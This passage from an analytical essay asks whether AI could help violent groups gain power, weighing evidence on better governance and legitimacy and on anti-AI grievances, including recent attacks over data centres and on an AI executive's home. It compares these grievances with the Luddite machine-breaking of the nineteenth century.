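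In the best test, Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied 500 Afghan villages, half of which were randomly chosen to receive elected councils and grants for local projects. People in those villages thought better of the government, and violence fell in some areas, but not near the Pakistani border. Better services can therefore change attitudes, but they did not save the Afghan government in 2021.

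Fair treatment may matter more than speed. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that they were more likely to obey the law if they considered the authorities legitimate, which depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly. The finding may not fully apply to people under rebel rule. An AI judge that took no bribes might seem fairer than a corrupt human one, but a person who lost a case would still know that the armed group had chosen the judge.

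AI could probably best help a group win consent by improving how it governs, because people can see the benefits without trusting any propaganda. Winning consent this way takes years, during which an armed group has to hold territory, so better administration would mainly help a group keep control it already had.

### Grievances about AI

AI could also help a violent movement that doesn't use it. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, mentions research on how job losses and isolation caused by AI might create new grievances, and how AI executives and data centres might become targets.

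The argument is that AI may harm people faster than courts, welfare systems and legislatures can respond. A worker may lose a job, or a claimant a benefit, because of an automated decision that no official accepts responsibility for, so some people may turn their anger on the technology's visible owners instead. Losing a profession can also mean losing social standing, which may matter to people as much as the income.

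There are early signs of such violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Nobody has shown that an organisation directed either attack. Hundreds of millions of people have some reason to worry about AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it, so grievance alone predicts violence very poorly.

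Earlier protests against machines suggest that violence of this kind can delay a technology without changing who governs. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed nearly a thousand knitting frames in a few months of 1811. In 1830 farm labourers broke threshing machines across southern England, and research on those riots found that affected counties adopted the machines more slowly. The same governing class remained in power.

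A modern movement could combine a much larger grievance with AI's ability to get sympathisers to act, which accounted for most of AI's effect on behaviour in the petition experiments. This combination is the strongest case for AI helping a small group gain a programme and a following. But established parties and trade unions can campaign on the same grievance, and their supporters can vote or strike without risking prison. If a violent group still won those supporters first, it would have gained power through mass support and would no longer be small. Its founders would then depend on thousands of new members, who could refuse their orders or choose another leader.
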